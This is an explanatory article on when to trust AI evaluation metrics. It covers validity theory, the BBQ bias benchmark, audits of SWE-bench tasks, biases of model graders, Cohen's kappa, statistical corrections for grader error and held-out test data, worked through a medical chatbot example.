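# When to trust an AI evaluation metric: labels, held-out data, baselines, decision costs and uncertainty

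## What it means for a metric's result to be valid

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs on a set of test items into a number, such as the share of exam questions that a chatbot answers correctly or the share of harmful requests that it refuses. Developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a system, buyers to choose between products, and regulators to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. All of them want to know how the system will behave on questions it has not been asked yet.

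A benchmark is a set of test items together with a metric for scoring the answers. An item's reference label is the answer or verdict that the scorer treats as correct. The construct is the ability or tendency that people want the metric to measure, such as reasoning or social bias. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people infer it from the answers. Reliability is how little a score changes when someone repeats the test. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports people's interpretation of a score.

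### From an output to a claim

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. It asks the old and new versions the same 200 questions. The old version gets 140 right (70%) and the new one 164 (82%), so the company announces that the new version is safer. The company took several steps to get from the chatbot's answers to that claim.

The chatbot's output depends on the test conditions as well as on what the chatbot can do. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, many language models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list, whichever options appear there. The channel matters too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds that scores collected through the programming interface do not reliably carry over to the chat window that customers use.

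Next, a person or a program compares the output with the reference label. The label may be wrong, but the comparison can fail even when the label is right, for instance when a program looks for "500 mg" and the chatbot wrote "half a gram". In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of models with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten shared benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On four other shared benchmarks, where a program looked for an exact match in free text, it was only 0.25, probably because the two studies had prompted the models differently and so got differently formatted answers. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but formatting alone can evidently change a ranking.

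The scorer then averages the marks, which gives a minor mistake about taking a tablet with food the same weight as a tenfold overdose. The average also depends on which 200 questions the company happened to pick, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the company repeatedly drew 200 new questions from the same source and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For 164 correct answers out of 200, or 82%, the interval runs from roughly 76% to 87%.

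Finally, the claim of being "safer" is about patients, who leave out their other medicines, misspell drug names and ask follow-up questions. The 200 questions may include no examples of this behavior.

### One number, several readings

Whether a test is valid depends on what someone concludes from its scores. The claim that the new version did better on these 200 questions requires correct labels and correct arithmetic. The claim that it does better on questions of this kind also requires that the 200 be a fair sample and that the gap be too large to put down to luck, which 12 points on 200 questions probably is. The claim that it is safer in use requires a different kind of evidence, showing that patients' real questions resemble the test and that the errors the test catches are the ones that hurt people.

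More data solves only some problems with a metric's validity. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes generalizing from a sample of items to more items of the same kind from generalizing to the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Larger tests and tighter intervals help with the first but not the second. In the lab's example, a coding benchmark uses problems copied from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are those that had the site in their training data, so their repeatable scores reflect memory of particular solutions.

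The policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reduces validity to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. The brief attributes this problem more to how people interpret and market the results than to the questions.

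### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced this problem earlier with their own tests. According to the Cambridge Assessment history *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, until about 1950 they mostly treated validity as a fixed property of a test and expressed it as a statistic showing how well scores agreed with some other measure. That approach requires a trustworthy outside measure, which doesn't exist for a trait such as anxiety.

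*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and treats validation as the defence of a proposed interpretation. In one example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no defence if it is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, another person could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then looks for results that would fit one interpretation but not the other. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if scores are also related to poor thinking under electric shock, but not to social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl also asked whether a test of "interpretation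 of data" might really measure reading ability, and almost the same question now arises in AI.

Samuel Messick later combined the separate kinds of validity into one judgement of whether evidence and theory justify what people infer from scores and do with them. Michael Kane treated validation as an argument in which the tester writes out and defends each step from performance to conclusion. The testing profession's *Standards* now similarly define validity as the degree of support for interpreting scores for a proposed use. *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes this definition, then asks why such a simple idea has occupied scholars for so long.

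Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. On that view, if "reasoning" is only a loose name for unrelated skills, no test can validly measure it, however useful the scores may be. Stanford AIMS Lab uses Borsboom's condition to define validity and Messick's gathering of evidence to assess it, arguing that the causes of scores can't be determined from the scores alone. This approach seems sensible, and it keeps Cronbach and Meehl's requirement that whoever proposes an interpretation of the scores must justify it.

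Construct validity gained prominence in AI evaluation in 2021. That year, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought it to research on algorithmic fairness; *BiAxisBias* (2026) cites them and Messick for the point that construct validity concerns what a score means, not only whether a test gives repeatable results. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a position paper for NeurIPS 2021, applied the idea to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. They argued that a finite set of images or sentences cannot represent "visual understanding" or "language understanding", just as the museum in the Grover children's book behind their title cannot hold everything in the world. They did not deny that such benchmarks are useful. The concern has since become common, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks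 for construct validity.

### BBQ: precise scores, doubtful construct

*BBQ*, a benchmark by Parrish and colleagues (2021), tests whether language models fall back on social stereotypes. Each item has a short story, a question and three possible answers. Two answers name people or groups, and the third is some version of "not enough information". Some stories omit the fact needed to answer the question, so the third answer is correct. Others include that fact, to test whether the model follows a stereotype instead. In one item that Desai and colleagues reproduce, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong, which the story doesn't reveal.

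BBQ has 58,492 items in 11 categories. If a model got 90% of them right, the simplest calculation would put the 95% confidence interval at about a quarter of a percentage point either side. That score would be very precise, but it is much less clear what it measures. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the story leaves the matter open. A biased model can also look fair. 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, a Taiwanese news report on Stanford research, describes one that has learned to recognize trick questions and picks "don't know". The report describes some bias benchmarks as closer to tests of reading comprehension.

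Desai and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, tested the suspicion with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that models should rank more similarly on two benchmarks that measure the same thing than on two that measure different things. BBQ's rank correlations were on average 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). By this measure, BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning than to bias. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, was still clearly grouped with benchmarks of its own kind, so the method does not make every benchmark look like a reasoning test. The BBQ result matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial model releases.

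*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reached a similar result with a different method. It builds on item response theory, a technique from psychological testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. BenchMIRT lets several abilities contribute to one answer. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and two main dimensions emerged, general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlated 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. For six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests, the absolute correlation with safety was between 0.84 and 0.91. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology, correlated −0.89 with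 reasoning, because its scoring rewards a model for failing to supply the knowledge, even if the model simply lacks it.

Neither study proves that BBQ measures only reasoning. Strong models do well on most tests, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general ability before comparing benchmarks, so it may account for part of the link. The models in Ai2's study all date from March 2025 or earlier, and the two dimensions it found depend on which benchmarks it included. A separate bias dimension is unlikely to appear in a collection with few bias tests. BBQ also has a bias score, separate from accuracy. When a story supplies the answer, this score counts how many of the replies that name a person or group follow the stereotype. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains that low accuracy need not mean bias, because accuracy does not record which wrong answer the model chose.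 High accuracy on BBQ is therefore decent evidence that a model reads such stories carefully but weak evidence that it is free of prejudice, and adding another 50,000 items of the same kind would not change that.

### An invented example: grading medical answers

Clinicians at the company with the medical chatbot cannot read every answer, so the company uses a model grader, a language model that scores another system's outputs in place of a person. Model-graded scores call for some care because they may partly reflect the grading method. Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those that use a model grader and those that do not, and found that sharing a scoring method predicted similar rankings of models, while sharing a construct did not.

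To check its grader, the company collects 1,000 of the chatbot's answers. A panel of clinicians reads them all and finds 50 unsafe. The grader, run separately, flags 90.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel finds unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Panel finds safe | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Four common metrics come out of this one table:

- Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
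- The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake: 50 of 950, or 5.3%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 40 of 90, or 44%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers on which grader and panel agree: 940 of 1,000, or 94%.

An advertisement would probably quote the 94%. A clinician who has to review the flags would notice that more than half are false alarms, and a patient would care most about the ten unsafe answers that got through. Precision also depends on how common unsafe answers are. If the chatbot improved until only 10 answers in 1,000 were unsafe, a grader with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag about 8 unsafe answers and 52 safe ones, so its precision would drop to about 13%.

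Using the grader's labels in the table instead of the panel's would also overstate the share of the chatbot's answers that are unsafe, giving 9% when the panel found 5%. The grader's 80% recall is uncertain too, because it is based on only 50 unsafe answers. The 95% interval is roughly 67% to 89%, so the grader might miss anywhere from one in nine unsafe answers to one in three.

Six conditions should hold before the company relies on any of these figures. The panel's verdicts must be sound reference labels. The 1,000 answers must be held-out data, meaning that nobody used them to build or tune the grader. The grader must beat trivial strategies that involve no medical judgement. The company needs to know how well people do at the same task, and how high a score the labels allow. The point at which the grader raises a flag must reflect the harm of a missed danger relative to that of a false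 alarm. Each figure needs a stated uncertainty interval.

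## Reference labels: who or what decides the right answer

All four metrics for the company's grader depend on the panel's verdicts. If the clinicians pass a dangerous answer by mistake and the grader flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm, and the grader scores lower than one that missed the danger. The company therefore needs evidence of how accurate its labels are before it can learn much about its grader. Labels usually come from experts, automatic tests or another model, and each source has its own typical errors.

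### Experts

Suppose two clinicians on the panel read all 1,000 answers separately before the panel settles its verdicts. They should not see each other's marks, or the grader's, because people tend towards a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own labels, reporting that the form people used to check a model grader displayed the grader's verdict.

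The first clinician marks 60 answers unsafe and the second marks 50, and 35 answers are on both lists. They therefore agree on 35 unsafe answers and 925 safe ones, or 96%. But nearly all the answers are safe, so two people would often agree by luck. If each had handed out the same number of marks at random, both would have said "unsafe" 0.3% of the time (0.06 × 0.05) and "safe" 89.3% of the time (0.94 × 0.95), which makes 89.6% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the raters close:

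kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values from 0.61 are "substantial" and values from 0.81 are "almost perfect". The 94% agreement between the grader and the panel in the earlier table gives a kappa of only 0.54.

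The clinicians still disagree about 40 answers, so someone has to adjudicate, such as a third clinician who reads only those answers. The chatbot's unsafe rate is 7.5% if one clinician's mark is enough to make an answer unsafe, and 3.5% if both have to mark it. The panel's figure of 5% means the adjudicator upheld 15 of the 40 disputed marks. The company should choose its rule before it sees the results, and publish the rule with them.

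Experts can also disagree with earlier experts. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source software review proposed code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, all of which the projects had already accepted. Because there were so few changes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 54% to 80%. The reviewers also lacked the projects' usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR divides each AI model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this noise, so a model at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment is reasonable if the maintainers are equally over-strict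 with human and AI code, but nobody has shown that they are.

### Automatic tests

A program can check some answers without human judgement, and software is the usual example. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix. It does not receive the tests, which come from the project's developers, and its fix must pass all of them.

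The first version of SWE-bench had many faulty tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem they reported.

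Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had material flaws. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. One task, from the project pylint, is to improve the handling of type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but names its function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task had not requested. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

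These percentages describe tasks that a strong model found hard, so they don't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of all 500, and each had passed review by three experts. Reading a task and its tests seems to be a much weaker check than looking at why good solutions fail. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder one from Scale AI.

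That recommendation lasted less than five months. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the AI analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. In one broken task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI put the overall share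 of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, but nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter let through. If any of those are broken, the true share is higher. A model can still pass some broken tasks. One that passes 80.3% of all tasks fails only 19.7%, so if at least 27.4% are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones.

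### Answers that pass when they should fail

Auditing only a model's failures biases its score upward, because auditors can find right answers that the tests rejected but not wrong answers that the tests accepted. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks. Auditors study the 20 failures, decide that 8 were correct, and raise the score to 88. If 10 of the 80 passes were actually wrong, the true score is 78, and the audited score is less accurate than the original.

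OpenAI's February audit had this bias because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. The SWE-Bench Pro filter looked at more than failures and found some tests that were too lax. But the engineers flagged lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the pipeline flagged them in only 4.1%, so lax tests seem to be the harder kind of error to spot.

Other researchers have looked for wrong answers that were marked correct. *UTBoost* (2025) added automatically generated tests to SWE-bench Verified, repaired the program that reads the results, and found 169 wrong solutions that had counted as passes. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that a solution could pass all of the developers' tests and still be wrong. Of the solutions that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because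 they made extra changes to the program's behaviour. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the code affected by the fix from tests that run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. To find the second kind, it generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that catch them.

Human review provides similar evidence. METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and would have rejected roughly half of them, even after allowing for noise. Some of these fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, and whether "pass" is the wrong label for those depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The label is right if the benchmark measures bug repair, but wrong if people read the score as the share of issues a model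 could handle in place of a maintainer. The models also had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments.

METR also checked a few failures and found a wrongly rejected fix in only 1 of 27 issues, far below OpenAI's 59.4%. The way the failures were selected probably explains most of the gap. Faulty tests are more common among tasks that a strong model keeps failing, while METR's failures came from a mix of stronger and weaker models, which also fail sound tasks. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

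The remedy is to audit a random sample of both passes and failures. If the company's clinicians reread only the 90 answers that the grader flagged, they would find all 50 false alarms but none of the ten unsafe answers that it passed.

### Model graders and their biases

No program can test medical advice, so the company depends on its model grader. Such graders have known biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study, took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. Every grader it tried sometimes rated the padded version as better, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. The order of the answers also affected the verdicts, and only GPT-4 stayed consistent in more than 60% of cases when the order was swapped. Researchers have also reported that graders favor confident answers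 and their own writing.

The evidence on that last preference is mixed. The 2023 study was inconclusive because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the four models tested came from the same vendor as the grader, and the grader's average error was practically the same for that model as for the other three. However, that grader was matching titles to a catalogue, a task that leaves little room for preference.

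Removing every preference a grader shows would also be a mistake, because only human labels can show whether a preference is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that cancels a grader's preference for length. On a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher marks (a correlation of 0.79), and the method made the grader worse at picking out the best ones.

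The usual advice is therefore to compare the grader with people. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. The simplest way to get a representative sample is to choose cases at random. If the clinicians choose interesting cases instead, the grader's error rates on those cases may be a poor guide to its error rates on the rest.

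### Why high agreement is not enough

High agreement between a grader and humans does not ensure that the grader's overall rate is accurate, though many evaluators check no further once they find it. The company's grader agrees with the panel on 94% of answers, but its flagged rate is 4 points too high because it makes 50 false alarms and only 10 misses. If it made 30 of each, agreement would still be 94% and the flagged rate would be exactly right. Errors partly cancel out in real studies too. The catalogue grader made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so its overall rate was off by only 4 points.

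Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) turned this into a general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If a grader agrees with the true labels a share r of the time, its average score can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction, which is 6 points at 94% agreement. The errors for two versions of the chatbot could go in opposite directions, so the company could trust the grader's ranking without further evidence only if the versions' scores differed by more than 12 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

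A weak grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose an older model supplies the "correct" answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and several newer models get right every question it gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers disagrees with the grader's and counts as an error, so the best model ranks last. Dorner and colleagues proved this for the idealised case and found a milder version in practice. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in the exam benchmark MMLU, but when they used its answers as labels, the order of the ten best models changed drastically.

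The most thorough test of the usual practice is a set of simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). Arawjo simulated two or more truly equal groups, scored them with graders that varied in bias and noise, and counted how often a standard significance test reported a difference. A sound test should report one 5% of the time. On raw grader scores, the tests reported one far more often. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, the "almost perfect" band, and fell back to 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but even at a kappa of 0.81 the tests could report a false difference about 37% of the time.

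A plausible explanation for this is that noise in a grader's scores obscures all differences, including those caused by the grader's bias. When a precise grader slightly but consistently favors one group, it produces a small, steady gap that a significance test is good at detecting.

Arawjo also gives a real example, with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Six language models then graded the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' kappa with the human raters was 0.66, which most reviewers would accept. But a test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), mainly because the models marked essays on "Being busy" too generously and those on "Distance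 learning" slightly too harshly. Once the models' bias was corrected, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

### Correcting the average

The simplest correction comes from medicine. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave a formula for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The formula uses the grader's recall and its specificity, the share of safe answers that it passes. For the company's grader these are 80% and 94.7% (900 of 950).

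The derivation takes three steps, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out. A flag is either a caught danger or a false alarm, so:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

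true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If the chatbot then produces 2,000 new answers and the grader flags 12% of them, the estimated share of unsafe answers is (0.12 + 0.947 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.947 − 1), or about 9.0%. With these error rates, the flagged share is too high when fewer than 21% of answers are unsafe, as in this example, because false alarms outnumber misses, and it is too low above that point.

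The correction also gives a more accurate picture of the uncertainty. A standard 95% interval around the raw 12% runs from about 10.6% to 13.5%, which doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues' formula adds the uncertainty about recall and specificity, giving an interval of roughly 6% to 12%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to compare scientific reviews by people and by AI. A model classified 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or not. On 164 pairs that people had also labeled, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (recall) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity). The study used these figures to correct its rates and repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times on resampled data to get intervals. It stated its main assumption, that the model's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

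### Prediction-powered inference

A second method avoids recall and specificity altogether and measures the grader's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. For the company it would work like this:

1. The grader reads the 2,000 new answers and flags 12%.
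2. Clinicians label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find 18 unsafe (9%).
3. The grader reads those 200 as well and flags 25 (12.5%), so on average it is 3.5 points too high.
4. The company subtracts that error from the first figure: 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%.
5. It calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty from both groups of answers.

The grader can have any amount of bias, because the third step measures the bias and the fourth removes it. But the method requires the 200 answers to be a random sample.

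But it doesn't always save work. Suppose that 14 of the 200 answers were both flagged by the grader and unsafe according to the clinicians. The interval is then 8.5% plus or minus 4.0 points. The clinicians' 200 labels alone give 9.0%, also plus or minus 4.0 points, so the 2,000 extra verdicts don't narrow the interval. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight, usually between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as the human average plus the weight times the difference between the grader's two averages, and notes that any fixed weight leaves it unbiased. The best weight here is about 0.49, which gives 8.8% plus or minus 3.2 points. The clinicians would have to label about 300 answers to match that precision without the grader.

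These savings have a limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method of this general kind can make human labels worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between grader and human verdicts, however many answers the grader reads. They also proved that this factor is at most 2 when the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the system under test succeeds. This applies to the company because its grader agrees with the panel on 94% of the original answers, and 95% of those answers are safe. The squared correlation on those answers is 0.32, so the grader can make 100 labels worth at most about 150. Even a factor of two would be useful when clinicians charge by the hour, but the company would still need them to label many of the answers.

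Arawjo reached similar figures by simulation. At a squared correlation of 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, using the grader was equivalent to having about one and a half times as many human labels. Below 0.2, the grader was hardly worth using. By that standard, the company's grader is usable but not good.

The same simulations support the correction. Arawjo adapted nine common significance tests to prediction-powered inference and ran them about 3.7 million times on groups with no real difference. The tests gave false positives close to 5% of the time, even when several grader biases were present at once. With the student essays, Arawjo redrew the human-labelled sample 300 times, and the corrected procedure produced a publishable false finding in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as the human labels alone. These results depend on choosing the human-labelled items at random and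 on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, and the essays are a single dataset. But the case against significance tests on raw grader scores looks strong, because one steady bias is enough to make them unreliable.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen formula can reuse old human labels, while prediction-powered inference normally needs fresh ones for each system. The original 1,000 answers were 5% unsafe and the new batch is about 9% unsafe, but the difference doesn't matter for the formula, because recall is measured only on unsafe answers and specificity only on safe ones. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, and show that prediction-powered estimates can be wrong when the share of unsafe answers differs between the labelled set and the new batch.

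Reusing old labels is safe only if the grader has the same error rates on the new system. Suppose the new version of the chatbot still gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, but writes in a more hesitant style that raises the grader's false-positive rate from 5.3% to 8%. The grader now flags 11.6% of answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives an estimate of 8.5% unsafe answers, and the company wrongly concludes that its chatbot has become much more dangerous.

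Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. This benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler knew that Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. Mistral Large then graded the answers, and Fiedler used several methods to try to recover the difference.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
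|---|---|---|
| Raw grader verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts give the wrong winner with apparent confidence, and the shared correction makes the result much worse. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, and the smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. The company's grader has a J of 0.75. Mistral Large had 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ gave the right winner, but it tripled the lead, and its interval misses the true value.

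The methods had less trouble with mathematics questions. The models performed almost equally on these, and PPI++ correctly found no clear difference, but the raw verdicts and the shared correction still ranked Qwen first. Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate J separately for each system and report the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, they should not use the same error rates for both systems. If J itself is low, they should weaken the claim instead of searching for a method that supports it.

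Too few labels can also make a correction unreliable. In the catalogue study, the specificity for one set of films depended on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible for a share. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone when labels are few, because it estimates its weight from those same labels. Arawjo's package doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels per group and recommends at least 30. Those are minimums for a valid test, and a precise estimate needs many more. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labels, even with unlimited grader verdicts.

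No correction can fix mistakes in the human labels. Both methods adjust the grader's average towards what the clinicians would have said, so if the clinicians routinely overlook a dangerous drug interaction, the corrected figure won't account for it either. The labels also have to be new to the grader. If the company's engineers adjust the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes on the 200 labelled answers, it will do better on those 200 than on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating, and advises tuning a grader on one set of labelled answers and correcting it with another.

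## Held-out data: showing that the test was unseen

Arawjo's advice to tune a grader on one set of answers and correct it with another applies to any metric. A score on items used to build or choose a system is usually too high, even if every label is right. Suppose the company's engineers write 20 versions of the grader's instructions, try them all on the 1,000 labelled answers, and keep the version with the highest recall. Suppose also that the wording makes no difference, so every version would catch 80% of unsafe answers in the long run. Because only 50 of the answers are unsafe, chance alone typically shifts a version's measured recall by 5 or 6 points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would have a measured recall of about 90%. The engineers would report a ten-point improvement, but recall on new answers would still be about 80%.

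Held-out data avoids this problem, but the company has to show that nobody has already used the items or their labels. This is difficult because test data can leak in several ways.

### How test data leaks

Contamination happens during training. Language models are trained on huge collections of web text, so a benchmark posted online can end up in the training data without anyone intending it. If the company tested its chatbot on a published pharmacy exam, the training data for the underlying model might have included the answer key.

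Near-duplicates in the training data can compromise a test even when none of the exact test items appear there. The company's 1,000 answers might include a dozen about taking ibuprofen with blood thinners. If the engineers randomly put 700 answers in a tuning set and 300 in a test set, some of the dozen will probably land in each, and the grader will be tested on answers that closely resemble ones the engineers have studied. WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, has near-duplicates by design because it consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that has seen one sentence of a pair can work out the other. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that four models could each write out between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's test items, although two of them reproduced very little of most other benchmarks.

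The solution is to split the data by groups instead of by single items. The company could keep all answers about one medicine, or all answers to one patient, on the same side of the split. It could also tune on answers from before June and test on later ones. These splits support different claims. Splitting by medicine shows how well the grader works on medicines its designers did not consider, while splitting by date comes closer to how the grader will be used next month.

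Evaluators also leak data when they adjust a prompt, a threshold or a model grader after looking at the test labels. They easily overlook this because they are not training a model. The usual precaution is to open the test set only once, after finalizing the instructions and the threshold.

### What a held-out test guarantees

If the items are independent random draws and nobody has used them, mathematics limits how misleading the score can be. For one system and n items, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 says that the chance of an error larger than e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). If people compare k systems, the chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than e is at most k times as large. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives a limit that holds for all k scores at once, with 95% confidence:

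e = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

The table applies the formula to the company's grader. Accuracy depends on all 1,000 answers, but recall depends only on the 50 unsafe ones.

| Versions compared, all fixed in advance | Largest error in accuracy (points) | Largest error in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 28.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 35.9 |

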